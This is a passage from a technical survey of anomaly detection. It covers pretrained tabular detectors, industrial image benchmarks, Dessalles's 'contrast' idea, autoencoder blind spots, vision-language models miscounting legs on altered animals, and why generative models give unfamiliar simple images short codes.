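Some recent detectors use a model pretrained on a broad range of tables, text or images. TabPFN, for example, is pretrained to predict one column of a table from the others. It takes a new table as input and makes its predictions without further training. Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026) turned it into a detector in *MacrOData* by using it to predict each column of a record in turn and averaging the errors. This assumes that an anomaly breaks the relationships between columns. In the garage example, an electric van with a manual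 gearbox should score high, because the fuel would lead the model to predict an automatic.

FoMo-0D's developers trained it on synthetic tables that contained outliers. They drew normal records from mixtures of bell curves, and outliers from the same curves with larger variances. A user only has to supply normal records, but the developers had already decided what anomalies look like when they generated the training data.

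A language model can also use column names. It may have learned from its training text that a person can't be 430 years old, even if the table has no rule about age. The detector in *f-Divergence Self-Play for Tabular Anomaly Detection via Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the column names while a language model generates artificial records one column at a time. The generated values are clearly anomalous at first and become more realistic in later rounds.

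Vision-language models are trained on images and text, so a user can ask one whether a photograph shows a damaged bottle without providing photographs of normal bottles. This assumes that the anomaly resembles what people usually describe as damage, so it works less well when the defect depends on the specification. For example, a bottle with a blue cap is defective only if the factory ordered red caps, and the model has to be told this. Developers often train these models further. *IAD-R1* (2025) explains that AnomalyGPT learned from simulated defects and reports whether and where there is an anomaly without requiring the user to set a threshold.

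### Results in industrial inspection

The standard test for images has been MVTec AD, which has 3,629 normal images for training and 1,725 images for testing, covering 15 kinds of objects and materials. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen defective image gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

PatchCore reached 99.1 per cent in 2021. Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026), in *Reproducing INP-Former*, retrained INP-Former as a single model for all 15 categories and got 99.67 per cent, compared with the published 99.7. They used the original code but did not help develop the method, so their result is an independent confirmation. *Statistical Non-linear Reconstruction Loss for Image Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports 99.0 per cent for its own detector. Scores are now so close to 100 per cent that the benchmark can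 no longer distinguish good methods from better ones.

*The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck et al., 2025) therefore introduced a harder test with eight scenarios and more than 8,000 images. It includes transparent and overlapping objects, very small defects, and lighting that differs from the training images. MVTec, the company that publishes the dataset, keeps the correct answers for part of it secret and scores submissions on its own server.

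Liang and Osorio Rivera also trained INP-Former on the new dataset, where its AUROC on the public test images was only 63.4 per cent. They then varied how much information reaches the decoder. In a version without the method's two additional training terms, giving the decoder all the image's features instead of six prototypes lowered the AUROC from 64.8 to 59.9 per cent, perhaps because the decoder could then copy the defects. In the full model, one prototype did better than six, with an AUROC of 65.8 per cent, although on the old dataset it had done worse, with 98.4 against 99.7 per cent. The right amount of compression therefore depends on the data, and a factory without labelled defects can't easily find it. Each of these figures comes from a single training run, so differences of two or three points may be partly due to chance.

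INP-Former's scores rose with the size of the defect. Liang and Osorio Rivera had expected large defects to be the hardest for it, because they leave fewer normal patches for the prototypes. Of the 250 images with the smallest defects in the old dataset, only 63.6 per cent scored above a threshold two standard deviations above the average for normal images.

Other measures assess how well a detector locates a defect. AU-PRO measures how much of each defective region the detector marks, averaged over thresholds that wrongly mark up to a fixed share of the normal pixels. With that share limited to 5 per cent, INP-Former scored 34.5 per cent on the secret test images with familiar lighting, and 37.1 with a single prototype. PatchCore's published score on the same images is 41.9 per cent at a resolution of 512 × 512 pixels, but only 28.8 at 256 × 256. Resolution can therefore matter more than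 the choice between the two methods, and because INP-Former used 392 × 392, these figures don't show which is better.

*SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) returned to PatchCore's memory bank but used a newer pretrained network, overlapping image sections and artificial changes in brightness. It reports F1, which combines pixel-level precision and recall at a single threshold. The table shows average F1 scores in per cent on the secret test images.

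| Detector | Familiar lighting | With unfamiliar lighting mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| EfficientAD | 15.4 | 8.0 |
| ISVL, the best entry of 2025 | 53.8 | 51.4 |
| SuperADD | 57.4 | 54.4 |

The official server calculated the SuperADD scores, so they are more reliable than scores that developers compute themselves, although Roming and colleagues still chose the rivals. PatchCore's very low F1 probably comes partly from its threshold, since it does much better on AU-PRO, which covers many thresholds. SuperADD sets its threshold by setting aside an eighth of the normal training images, finding the value that 95 per cent of their local scores fall below, and multiplying it by about 1.3 to 1.5.

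Scores also differ widely between products, which the averages don't show. With familiar lighting, SuperADD reached 88.5 per cent on fabric but 11.6 per cent on cans, and its score on cans fell to 0.4 per cent when the lighting varied. Roming and colleagues report that SuperADD often fails to detect missing parts, such as a piece broken off a wall plug or the contents of an empty vial.

### Results on tables

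Learned features have less of an advantage on tables. The usual benchmark is ADBench, a collection of 57 datasets. The best published method in 2024 was DTE, which is based on diffusion models, networks that learn to remove noise from data. The runner-up was the k-nearest-neighbour method from 2000, which scores a record by its distance to the kth closest training record. Ding and colleagues show that one version of DTE ranks records in exactly the same order as their average squared distance to the k nearest neighbours. FoMo-0D also performed about as well as the k-nearest-neighbour method.

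Ding and colleagues conclude that the anomalies in ADBench mostly resemble random noise in many columns at once. All three detectors assume this kind of anomaly, so they do well on the benchmark. ADBench is a weaker test of how well they detect records that are odd in only a few columns.

Ding and colleagues' own benchmark, MacrOData, has 2,446 datasets. In 790 of them, a column marks real faults, fraud or other anomalies. Another 856 are classification datasets in which the largest class counts as normal and the rest as anomalous, and 800 are synthetic. Ding and colleagues compared 14 detectors that had normal records to learn from. The table gives the average rank of nine of them, where 1 would mean a detector came first on every dataset.

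| Detector | Type | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| OutFormer | Pretrained network | 4.84 |
| EGMM | Classical, ensemble of bell-curve mixtures | 4.88 |
| TabPFN, adapted | Pretrained network | 5.22 |
| FoMo-0D | Pretrained network | 6.20 |
| LOF | Classical, compares local densities | 6.20 |
| k-nearest neighbours | Classical | 6.68 |
| DTE-C | Network trained on each dataset | 6.78 |
| Isolation forest | Classical | 9.56 |
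| NPT-AD | Network trained on each dataset | 11.44 |

Pretrained networks did well, but so did EGMM, which scores a record by its probability under a mixture of bell curves. EGMM was much slower than OutFormer and FoMo-0D. Networks trained separately on each dataset mostly did worse than the better classical methods. *ICLAD* (2026) reviews earlier studies and finds that deep models don't consistently beat strong classical ones on tabular data.

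Part of the explanation is that Ding and colleagues averaged each method's results over several configurations, which hurts methods that work well only with the right one. The pretrained networks did not require choosing a configuration. Averaging is reasonable because a user without labelled anomalies has no good way to find the right configuration.

The success of OutFormer and FoMo-0D may not be an independent result, because some of the researchers behind the benchmark appear to have developed these detectors. Other researchers developed TabPFN, although Ding and colleagues adapted it themselves. Its high rank is therefore somewhat better evidence that pretraining helps.

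### Detection without examples of the product

What a detector learns about normal products doesn't transfer well to new ones. Liang and Osorio Rivera took a version of INP-Former trained on a different industrial dataset and tested it on MVTec AD without adaptation. Its AUROC was 69.2 per cent on MVTec AD and 51.5 per cent on VisA, another inspection benchmark, where it was hardly better than guessing. Manufacturers that often change their products want to avoid retraining, which is one reason for the interest in vision-language models.

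*DriftAD* (2026) compares detectors that see only two normal images of each product, by pixel-level AUROC on MVTec AD. Averaged over the 15 categories, PatchCore scores 93.3 per cent, AnomalyGPT 95.6, the vision-language method WinCLIP 96.0, and DriftAD 97.0. Most of the gap between PatchCore and WinCLIP comes from one category, a wire grid, where PatchCore scores 62.6 and WinCLIP 97.7. Without the grid, WinCLIP's lead shrinks from 2.7 points to 0.4. Pretraining on language may therefore help a lot with some products and very little with others. MVTec AD is an easy dataset. The comparison is also not independent, because the paper that reports these figures introduces DriftAD.

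Large multimodal models, which can discuss an image in words, can attempt the task without any normal images. In the zero-shot tests of *IAD-R1*, the model gets only a text prompt and the image to inspect. *RobustMAD* (2026) credits a 2025 benchmark called MMAD with the first systematic comparison of such models on industrial inspection, but criticizes its multiple-choice format because inspectors ask open-ended questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions also can't be compared with AUROC, which measures how well a detector ranks images. Listing "scratch", "dent" and "missing part" as possible answers would also tell the model what to look for.

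## Can neural detectors notice a defect nobody anticipated?

An inspector who tells a model what to look for has already anticipated the defect. In his 2019 essay, Dessalles argued that statistical detectors always need this kind of help, because they find anomalies only along dimensions they are set up to monitor. He wrote that many decisions depend on details nobody expected, such as the defects you notice when buying a second-hand car. An erased eyebrow is another such detail, since face recognition systems aren't built to check for eyebrows.

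### Why an erased eyebrow can look like noise

Dessalles argues that a standard network has no mechanism for distinguishing a large departure along a few dimensions from small departures along many. When a detector adds up the differences, the two can get the same score.

Suppose each instance consists of 10,000 numbers. In normal data, the numbers are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The detector scores an instance by its squared distance from the mean, which is the sum of the squares of its numbers. Each square averages 1, so the sum averages 10,000, with a standard deviation of √20,000, or about 141.

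Changing one number to 10 adds only about 99 to the sum, or 0.7 of a standard deviation, even though a normal number would be that large only about once in 10^23 cases. Adding noise with a variance of 0.01 to every number has almost the same effect, because it adds 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. The detector therefore usually rates both instances as normal. With a threshold that flags 1 per cent of normal instances, it would flag only about 5 per cent of those in which one number is 10.

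A score that picks out the odd number does far better than the squared distance. By Dessalles's formula for features that come in degrees, a value 10 standard deviations above the mean has a rarity of about 77 bits. It takes about 13 bits to specify which of the 10,000 numbers it is and one more to specify that it is too high, which leaves over 60. With a threshold of 10 bits, this score would flag any number more than about 5.3 standard deviations from the mean. At the same rate of false alarms, the squared distance would miss about half the instances with one number 21 standard deviations from the mean.

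This score doesn't need to know beforehand which number will be odd, as long as all 10,000 are on its list.

Sometimes the best description of a defect covers every number instead of naming one. If the variance of every number rises by 10 per cent, the largest number grows by only about 5 per cent, but the squared distance rises by 1,000, or seven standard deviations, and so detects the change easily. A complexity score can detect it too, because "noisier than usual everywhere" is also a short description.

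The calculation also assumes that the numbers are independent, which is untrue of pixels. Suppose instead that they come in 100 blocks of 100, and that the numbers within a block are always equal in normal data. A number that differs from the other 99 in its block by just one standard deviation then breaks a rule that every normal instance follows. The squared distance would not reveal this, but a network that had learned to predict each number from the others would detect it, without being given the blocks in advance. Dessalles's argument is therefore weaker against detectors that learn which differences normally occur together than against those that add up raw differences.

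### Contrast, the proposed remedy

Dessalles's remedy is an operation he calls contrast. When people see a face with half a beard, he suggests, the brain subtracts the face it expected, and the missing half stands out. His slides for a 2019 talk, *Contrasting artificial intelligence with human intelligence* (Dessalles, 2019), give the operation as a formula:

contrast(o) = Std(o − P(o))

Here o is the object and P(o) is the closest prototype, or typical case. Std divides each difference by its standard deviation, or usual size. A cleaning step then sets small differences to zero.

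In the example with 10,000 numbers, the prototype is zero everywhere. If cleaning removes everything below 5 standard deviations, nothing remains in more than 99 per cent of normal instances, and only the value 10 remains in the altered instance. With a limit of 3 standard deviations, about 27 ordinary numbers would also remain, so the limit has to rise with the number of dimensions.

The contrast between two images is itself an image, so the same network can process it. Dessalles hopes this would let a network recognize the missing eyebrow as an eyebrow, then give an explanation that an anomaly score alone can't provide, such as "this is not a house, it is lacking a door".

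In 2019 the idea was largely untested. A referee of Dessalles's essay complained that the draft had only about a page on its new techniques and asked whether they were feasible. Dessalles expanded that part, but the published essay still describes implementing contrast as ongoing research.

Cleaning can also remove the anomaly. Suppose an erased eyebrow covers 300 pixels whose shade normally varies a lot, so that 300 of the 10,000 numbers are each exactly 2 standard deviations from the mean. They add 900 to the squared distance, more than six times the standard deviation of the squared distance, but cleaning would discard all of them. Contrast therefore works best when the features describing the instance concentrate the defect in a few dimensions, for example with one feature for the whole eyebrow.

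The choice of prototype matters just as much. If P(o) is an average face, then glasses, a fringe or a tilted head will also remain after the cleaning. If P(o) is instead the most similar face in a collection, the collection must contain a close match with both eyebrows.

### What patch detectors already do

PatchCore already does something like contrast. It compares each patch of an image with the nearest stored patch, which serves as the prototype, and keeps only the largest distance, discarding the small differences. Specifying which of 784 patches has the largest distance takes about 10 bits, and a threshold based on the largest distances in normal images allows for them.

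PatchCore can find a crack on a hazelnut without being given its location, so Dessalles's claim that a detector must know in advance what to monitor no longer holds for location.

His essay partly explains this. He observes that a traditional network would learn to recognize faces equally well if someone scrambled the pixels of every photograph in the same way. It has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. Convolutional networks do, because they apply the same small filters all over an image. This locality gives compact regions short descriptions. An image of 224 × 224 pixels divides into 784 patches of 8 × 8 pixels, so specifying one patch takes about 10 bits, whereas specifying an arbitrary set of 64 pixels takes about 700.

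Comparing patches works less well for defects in how parts relate to each other. Suppose a box should contain one screw but contains two. Every patch of the photograph shows a normal piece of screw or cardboard, so the largest distance hardly changes, although the defect has a very short description, "two screws". Inspection researchers call this a logical anomaly, as opposed to a structural one such as a scratch, and MVTec has published a separate dataset for such cases, MVTec LOCO. Missing parts cause similar problems. For example, SuperADD often failed to detect empty vials.

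A detector could also check relations between numbers. Among 10,000 numbers there are about 50 million pairs and 167 billion triples. Naming a pair takes 26 bits and naming a triple takes 37, so a relation 10 standard deviations from its expected value would still leave about 40 bits of evidence after subtracting the bits needed to name it. That would be enough evidence, but checking 167 billion triples in every image would take too long. A practical detector has to learn which relations are worth checking, or someone has to choose them.

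### When the reconstruction includes the defect

An autoencoder's reconstruction could serve as the prototype that contrast requires. Subtracting it from the original should leave only the anomaly, but this fails if the autoencoder reconstructs the anomaly too.

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that this can happen even when the training data contain no anomalies. They begin with linear autoencoders, whose two networks only multiply and add. Once successfully trained, a linear autoencoder projects each instance onto a flat surface that fits the training data as closely as possible. It therefore rebuilds any point on that surface perfectly, however far the point lies from the training data.

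Suppose the training data lie close to the diagonal, at points such as (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The autoencoder stores each instance as a single number, its position along the diagonal. It rebuilds (1000, 1000) exactly, even though that point is far from all the training data, but rebuilds the ordinary point (2, 2.1) as (2.05, 2.05), with a squared error of 0.005. A detector based on this error would rank (1000, 1000) as more normal than (2, 2.1).

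Measuring the full code length would avoid this mistake. Reconstruction error covers only the corrections needed to turn the rebuilt instance into the original, and leaves out the bits for the stored number. A code designed for normal positions along the diagonal would need a very long codeword for 1000. Other researchers have added scores of this kind for the stored numbers, but Bouman and Heskes warn that they don't always work, because an anomaly can have stored numbers close to those of normal data.

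Most autoencoders aren't linear. Many consist of units called ReLUs, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input on unchanged. Far enough from the training data, moving further out may no longer switch any unit on or off, so the network behaves like a linear one there. Bouman and Heskes trained small ReLU networks on artificial two-dimensional data and found regions well outside the data with almost no reconstruction error. Networks of sigmoid units, whose output levels off for extreme inputs, did better there. But when the data formed two clusters, these networks also had low errors in the empty band between the clusters.

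Bouman and Heskes trained an autoencoder on images of handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s. It reduced each image to two numbers, so it couldn't copy its input. They then decoded the possible pairs of numbers into images and measured how well the autoencoder rebuilt each one. One image resembled none of the three digits but had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error for any training image was 8.47. Another autoencoder, trained on 0s and 1s, rebuilt a mixture of the two digits with an error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for its training images.

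These anomalies came from the decoder, so they are images it can reproduce especially well. Natural defects, such as a crack or a missing part, don't come from the decoder, so the experiment doesn't show how often autoencoders miss them. The effect also depended on the choice of digits and the network's random starting values, and it sometimes disappeared after one round of training and returned after the next. In one region with low errors, the decoded image was a slanted 1, which most people would accept as normal.

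An autoencoder with such a blind spot may do well on every available test. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for anomalies with low errors before relying on the detector. This can reveal a blind spot, but finding none doesn't prove that none exists.

### Features that drown out the anomaly

PatchCore uses the largest distance among an image's patches, but it calculates each patch's distance from all its features together, so Dessalles's objection still applies within each patch. It also applies to detectors that describe a whole image by a single list of learned features and measure its distance from normal images.

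Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023), in *No Free Lunch*, prove a general version of the calculation with 10,000 numbers. Normal instances have d independent features with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Anomalies differ only in that the mean of one feature is Δ. The detector flags instances that are improbable under the normal distribution, which in this case means those with a large squared distance. If the threshold is y standard deviations above the average squared distance, then for large d

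share of anomalies flagged − share of normal instances flagged ≈ Δ² × e^(−y²/2) / √(4πd)

A detector that guesses flags both groups equally often, so this difference measures how much better the detector is than guessing. Quadrupling d halves the difference. When the detector flags 1 per cent of normal instances and there are 100 features, it flags nearly all anomalies that have the value 10 in one feature. With 10,000 features it flags about 5 per cent of them, and with a million about 1.2 per cent.

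Reiss and colleagues conclude that richer features eventually make detectors worse, and that no detector can find every kind of anomaly without guidance. Their theorem applies to scores that treat all directions alike. A score that can single out one feature loses only one bit each time the number of features doubles, so with a million features the value of 10 would still contribute more than 50 bits.

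But this works only if the anomaly lies along a feature that has a short name. If the anomaly is an arbitrary mixture of all 10,000 features, specifying its direction to within 45 degrees would take about 5,000 bits, far more than the 77 available. How serious the problem is for a real network therefore depends on whether its features match the ways anomalies differ from normal data.

Reiss and colleagues measured this on photographs of faces and computer models of cars. In one test, the training images all had the same value of one attribute, such as hair colour, and images with any other value counted as anomalies. Each detector scored an image by its distance to the nearest training images. For comparison, Reiss and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the same features with labelled anomalies. The table shows the AUROC in per cent for features from DINO, a network pretrained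 on unlabelled images.

| What differs in the anomalies | Distance to normal images | Classifier trained on labelled anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| Car model | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Height from which the car is seen | 77.4 | 83.7 |
| Identity of the person | 100 | 100 |
| Facial expression | 60.0 | 89.2 |
| Hair colour | 58.5 | 87.1 |
| Hair style | 55.3 | 84.6 |
| Beard style | 60.6 | 94.2 |

The distance detects a new person or a new car model almost every time but is nearly useless for detecting beards. The features contain information about beards, as the classifier's 94.2 per cent shows, but other differences between faces obscure it. Of all the evidence on neural detectors, this result comes closest to confirming what Dessalles said about the eyebrow.

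The labels make the task harder. If all the training faces have black hair, a black-haired man in a strange hat counts as normal and an ordinary blonde woman counts as an anomaly. A detector that ranked the hat above the hair colour would score worse, even though that ranking isn't obviously wrong. Reiss and colleagues also didn't test a detector that takes the largest distance over patches, which might do better with beards.

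Reiss and colleagues also tested whether it helps to tell the detector which attribute to monitor. This time one value of the attribute was anomalous and all the others were normal. They trained a network to classify the normal images by the relevant attribute, then measured distances in its features. For facial expressions, this raised the AUROC to 70.8 per cent, compared with 49.7 to 54.8 for four detectors without guidance. When they trained the network to classify people's identities, the score for expressions was only 55.3 per cent. Wrong guidance can also make detection worse, as when a network trained to classify the angle of the car scored 67.1 per cent for unfamiliar car models, while the detectors without guidance scored between 75.0 and 87.9.

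*Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (2023) concludes from these results that a successful detector must choose the smallest set of attributes that includes the anomalous one. It argues that larger pretrained models are therefore unlikely to produce a single detector for every task. Nobody can follow this rule exactly when the anomalous attribute is unknown. A code for features is a compromise, because it can favour the attributes that seem most likely to matter without excluding any.

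### Animals with an extra leg

Vision-language models have extensive knowledge of what is normal, and because they answer in words, they might seem to avoid the problem of measuring distances. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this knowledge helps the models notice exceptions.

Vo and colleagues had an image generator draw well-known animals and add one leg to each, then checked the results by hand. This left 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. They asked five leading models of early 2025 "How many legs does this animal have?" and a similar question that told them to count the legs. They also altered logos, flags, chess positions, game boards and optical illusions, and made grids in which one cell broke the pattern. The models answered every question about unaltered images correctly, but only 2.1 per cent of those about the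 altered animals.

The table shows results for some of these models and for others that Vo and colleagues tested separately. All figures are percentages. A familiar answer is the one that would be right for the unaltered image or, in the grids, for a cell that followed the pattern.

| Model | Animals, correct | Chess pieces, correct | All seven subjects, correct | All seven subjects, familiar answer |
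|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0 | 26.7 | 16.0 | 76.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.5 | 8.7 | 13.9 | 76.6 |
| o4-mini | 0.2 | 44.1 | 20.3 | 73.7 |
| Grok-4 | 2.6 | 34.7 | 17.7 | 54.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4.8 | 84.7 | 30.7 | 57.4 |
| Molmo-72B | 48.9 | 36.8 | 36.4 | 23.9 |
| Moondream-2B | 74.4 | 35.1 | 33.3 | 46.8 |

The averages over all seven subjects somewhat overstate the models' ability because they include yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, on which guessing would score 50 per cent.

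People found the animals easy. Vo and colleagues showed 78 volunteers the pictures for a fixed time and let them take as long as they liked to answer. Volunteers who saw an altered animal for 0.2 seconds gave the right number half the time, and those who saw it for 2 seconds were right 94 per cent of the time.

The question told the models which feature to check, so a missing dimension can't explain their errors. Poor counting alone can't explain them either, because on the altered animals the models gave the familiar number 94 per cent of the time. To find out where the information about the extra leg is lost, Vo and colleagues examined a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision-S. They trained a simple classifier on the output of the model's image-processing component, and the classifier distinguished four-legged mammals from five-legged ones 95 per cent of the time. The full model was right only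 50 per cent of the time, because it nearly always answered "four".

Vo and colleagues conclude that the language model overrides what the vision part has detected. The classifier still reached 89 per cent on the language model's last layer, so most of the information about the fifth leg seems to survive until just before the answer. As with the beards, a classifier trained on labelled examples could find information that the system failed to use. But Dessalles expected the anomaly to disappear among small differences, whereas here knowledge of the typical animal overrides the evidence.

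This also suggests that contrast is harder than a subtraction. The models have learned the typical case well, but they output it instead of comparing it with the image. According to Vo and colleagues, models fail to detect the changes even when given both versions side by side.

The grids show that the effect doesn't require memorized facts. A cell's position determined how many dots or marks it contained, except in one cell. Vo and colleagues had invented the pattern, so the models couldn't have learned it from the internet. When asked about the odd cell, the five models were right 22 per cent of the time, and more than half of their wrong answers fit the pattern of the surrounding cells.

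When Vo and colleagues removed the background of the images, average accuracy over the seven subjects rose from 17 to 38 per cent. Showing GPT-4.1 two labelled examples, one of them a mammal with five legs, raised its accuracy on the animals from 10 to 25 per cent. Adding a hint that the animal had an unusual number of legs raised it to 61 per cent. The same examples and hint raised o4-mini's accuracy only from 0.2 to 8 per cent. o4-mini mostly stopped giving the familiar answer but still miscounted. Only someone who already suspects the defect can give such a hint.

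Training made the largest difference. Moondream-2B and the Molmo models can point to the objects they count. Although Moondream-2B is very small, it did better on the animals than GPT-5. When Molmo-72B pointed, it got 90 per cent of the animals right. This is good evidence that the weakness comes from how developers train and use these networks, not from neural networks as such.

GPT-5 and Grok-4 came out in the summer of 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. GPT-5 scored nearly twice as high as o4-mini on chess pieces but hardly any higher on animals, so the table is a poor guide to how the models of late 2026 would do on any one subject.

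### Which of Dessalles's claims have lasted

Dessalles states that neural networks have no mechanism for separating one large departure from many small ones. This is now too general, because detectors can do so by taking the largest distance over patches, without labelled defects. The statement is still accurate for detectors that compare whole images by a single distance in learned features, as the results on beards and facial expressions show.

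A weaker form of his claim that someone must choose the dimensions beforehand still holds. Nobody has to list them any more, but whoever selects the pretrained network and its training task largely determines which departures will count as anomalies. This choice is easy to overlook because a detector whose features suit the usual benchmarks seems to need no guidance.

Dessalles also wrote that networks can't detect impossible things, such as a house without a door, because they aren't connected to logical reasoning about how people would get in. Models that combine images with language now have much of the relevant knowledge. Vo and colleagues' results suggest that this knowledge can make a model less likely to report an exception, because its answer may be based on the strong expectation that houses have doors instead of on the picture.

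## Why generative models can rate unfamiliar images as more normal than their own data

A generative model used as a detector scores each image by its code length instead of answering questions, so it can't fall back on a familiar answer as the vision-language models did. But code length can mislead too. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that unfamiliar images can get shorter codes than images of the kind the model was trained on.

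A generative model called Glow was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. Glow needed an average of 3.46 bits per value to encode new CIFAR-10 photographs, but only 2.39 for photographs of house numbers from another collection, SVHN. That is about 10,600 bits for a whole CIFAR-10 photograph and about 7,300 for a house number. A detector that flags images with long codes would therefore flag the animals and vehicles before the house numbers.

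The same thing happened with small grey images. A Glow trained on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) used 2.96 bits per number to encode new clothing images and 1.83 to encode handwritten digits (MNIST). Two other types of generative model, PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder (VAE), also rated the unfamiliar images as more likely. The effect is not symmetric, though, because a Glow trained on house numbers does not give CIFAR-10 photographs shorter codes than new house-number images.

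Nalisnick and colleagues tried several simple remedies. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models changed almost nothing. Stopping early would not have helped either, because images of house numbers had the shorter codes throughout training. Images of a single colour had the shortest codes, at 0.59 bits per number.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by the house-number images lying inside the range of the CIFAR-10 photographs. The average colour values are similar, but the variances of the house-number images are 20, 11 and 21 per cent lower in the three colour channels. For a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the code length of a value x is a constant plus 0.72x² bits. Data with the same mean and half the variance therefore save 0.36 bits per value on average, or about 1,100 bits for the 3,072 values in an image. The researchers derived a similar formula for a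 simplified version of Glow, and it predicts shorter codes for the house-number images whatever parameters the model learns. The formula is a rough approximation, accurate only near the average image. But it also implies that fading an image towards grey should shorten its code, and they confirmed this for both collections.

### High density is not the same as typical

Although the model gives house numbers short codes, it never generates anything like them. A bell curve in many dimensions behaves similarly. Suppose a sample consists of 1,000 independent numbers, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is highest at the origin, where every number is 0. But each number adds 1 on average to the squared distance from the origin, so samples lie near a radius of √1,000, or about 31.6. About 99.7 per cent of them fall between 29.5 and 33.7. The chance that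 a sample falls within half the typical radius of the origin is less than 10^−138, even though the code length at the origin is 721 bits shorter than at radius 31.6.

The reason is that in 1,000 dimensions, a ball with half the radius has only 2^−1,000 of the volume. The density inside it is higher by a factor of at most 2^721, which is far too little to offset the smaller volume. The earlier coin example is similar. The sequence of 100 zeros had the shortest typical code because it was the most probable single sequence, but sequences with about 33 ones were so much more numerous that the source nearly always produced one of those.

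Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore propose testing whether images belong to the model's typical set. Let H be the model's entropy, the average code length of the instances it generates. A batch of M instances x1 to xM is in the typical set if

|(1/M) × sum of −log2 p(xi) − H| ≤ ε

for a small tolerance ε. For a single instance of the bell curve, this describes a thin shell around radius 31.6. The test flags a batch if its average code length is too long or too short. In practice, Nalisnick and colleagues replace H with the average code length of the training images. To set ε, they draw many batches from normal images that they kept out of training, and choose a tolerance that 99 per cent of these batches meet.

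With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42 per cent of pairs of house numbers and every batch of ten, while flagging about 1 per cent of normal batches. It is less useful when images arrive one at a time, and it fails if the unfamiliar images have the usual code length. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on celebrity faces, the average code length of CIFAR-10 photographs was closer to the training average than that of new faces was, so no tolerance could have separated the two. With a PixelCNN trained on clothing, the test flagged only 1 per cent of 25-image batches of letters.

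The test can also miss unusual points. In the bell curve example, a point whose first number is 31.6 and whose other 999 numbers are all 0 lies exactly on the shell, so the test counts it as typical. But no one would expect to draw that point, and it can be described in a few words. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) proposes using a model that converts normal images into bell-curve noise, then checking whether a new image's noise values fit that curve. This should detect such points, because 999 zeros clearly don't fit the curve.

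### Simple images get short codes from any model

Single-colour images and house numbers are both simple, as well as low in variance. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) measured the code lengths of 12 image collections under models trained on CIFAR-10. Single-colour images had the shortest codes, followed by handwritten characters, digits and clothing, which all have large empty backgrounds. Random noise had the longest codes.

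To isolate the effect, they took images of random noise and averaged the colours within blocks of 2 × 2 pixels, then 4 × 4, and so on up to 32 × 32, which left a single colour. The codes became shorter as the blocks grew, although none of the images resembled an animal or a vehicle.

Serrà and colleagues then measured complexity by compressing each image with PNG, JPEG2000 or FLIF, three file formats that can preserve every pixel. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96. Compressed size alone, which requires no training on CIFAR-10, detected house numbers about as poorly as the trained model Glow. Its AUROC was 7.7 per cent, compared with 8.3 per cent for Glow's code length, which means that both scores nearly always rated house numbers as more normal than CIFAR-10 images.

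Their remedy is to subtract the compressed length L(x) from the model's code length:

S(x) = −log2 p(x) − L(x)

They divide both lengths by the number of values in the image, and a high S indicates an anomaly. Suppose, with invented compressed lengths, that a compressor needs 5.0 bits per value for a typical CIFAR-10 photograph and 3.0 for a house number. The photograph then scores 3.46 − 5.0 = −1.54, and the house number scores 2.39 − 3.0 = −0.61. The house number scores higher because the model improves on the compressor much more for the kind of photograph it was trained on.

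The table shows the AUROC in per cent for models trained on CIFAR-10, with FLIF as the compressor. The third column uses a single-image version of the typicality test, which measures how far an image's log-likelihood is from the average. PixelCNN++ is an improved PixelCNN.

| Unfamiliar images | Code length, Glow | Distance from the average, Glow | Corrected score S, Glow | Corrected score S, PixelCNN++ |
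|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single colour | 2.4 | 96.3 | 100 | 100 |
| House numbers | 8.3 | 84.5 | 95.0 | 92.9 |
| Traffic signs | 60.9 | 68.9 | 93.1 | 87.0 |
| Celebrity faces | 62.1 | 45.8 | 86.3 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.2 | 57.6 | 73.6 | 53.5 |
| TinyImageNet | 66.3 | 58.5 | 71.6 | 58.9 |
| Random noise | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The correction helps most when the model had rated unfamiliar images as normal because they were simple. It helps much less with CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which contain everyday photographs about as complex as those in CIFAR-10. Serrà and colleagues point out that these datasets share some kinds of animals and vehicles with CIFAR-10, so a perfect score is unrealistic.

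Their comparison with other methods is unfair to the typicality test. They list its score of 0.42 for house numbers among the AUROC values, but that figure is the share of pairs that Nalisnick and colleagues flagged at one fixed threshold. The 84.5 per cent in the table better indicates how well a two-sided test can rank single images.

The corrected score also depends on the compressor. With a Glow trained on clothing, the AUROC for handwritten digits was 99.7 per cent using FLIF, 84.1 using PNG and 49.3 using JPEG2000. The correction can also make detection worse. In *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022), the uncorrected code length from a VAE trained on clothing detected random noise and photographs of rooms and other scenes (LSUN) perfectly, but the corrected score had AUROCs of only 49.0 and 50.8 per cent. Complex images also have long codes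 under the compressor, so subtracting L can remove the difference that made them detectable. Noise did not cause this problem for the models in the table, so the type of generative model matters too.

### A randomness deficiency with a compressor in place of K

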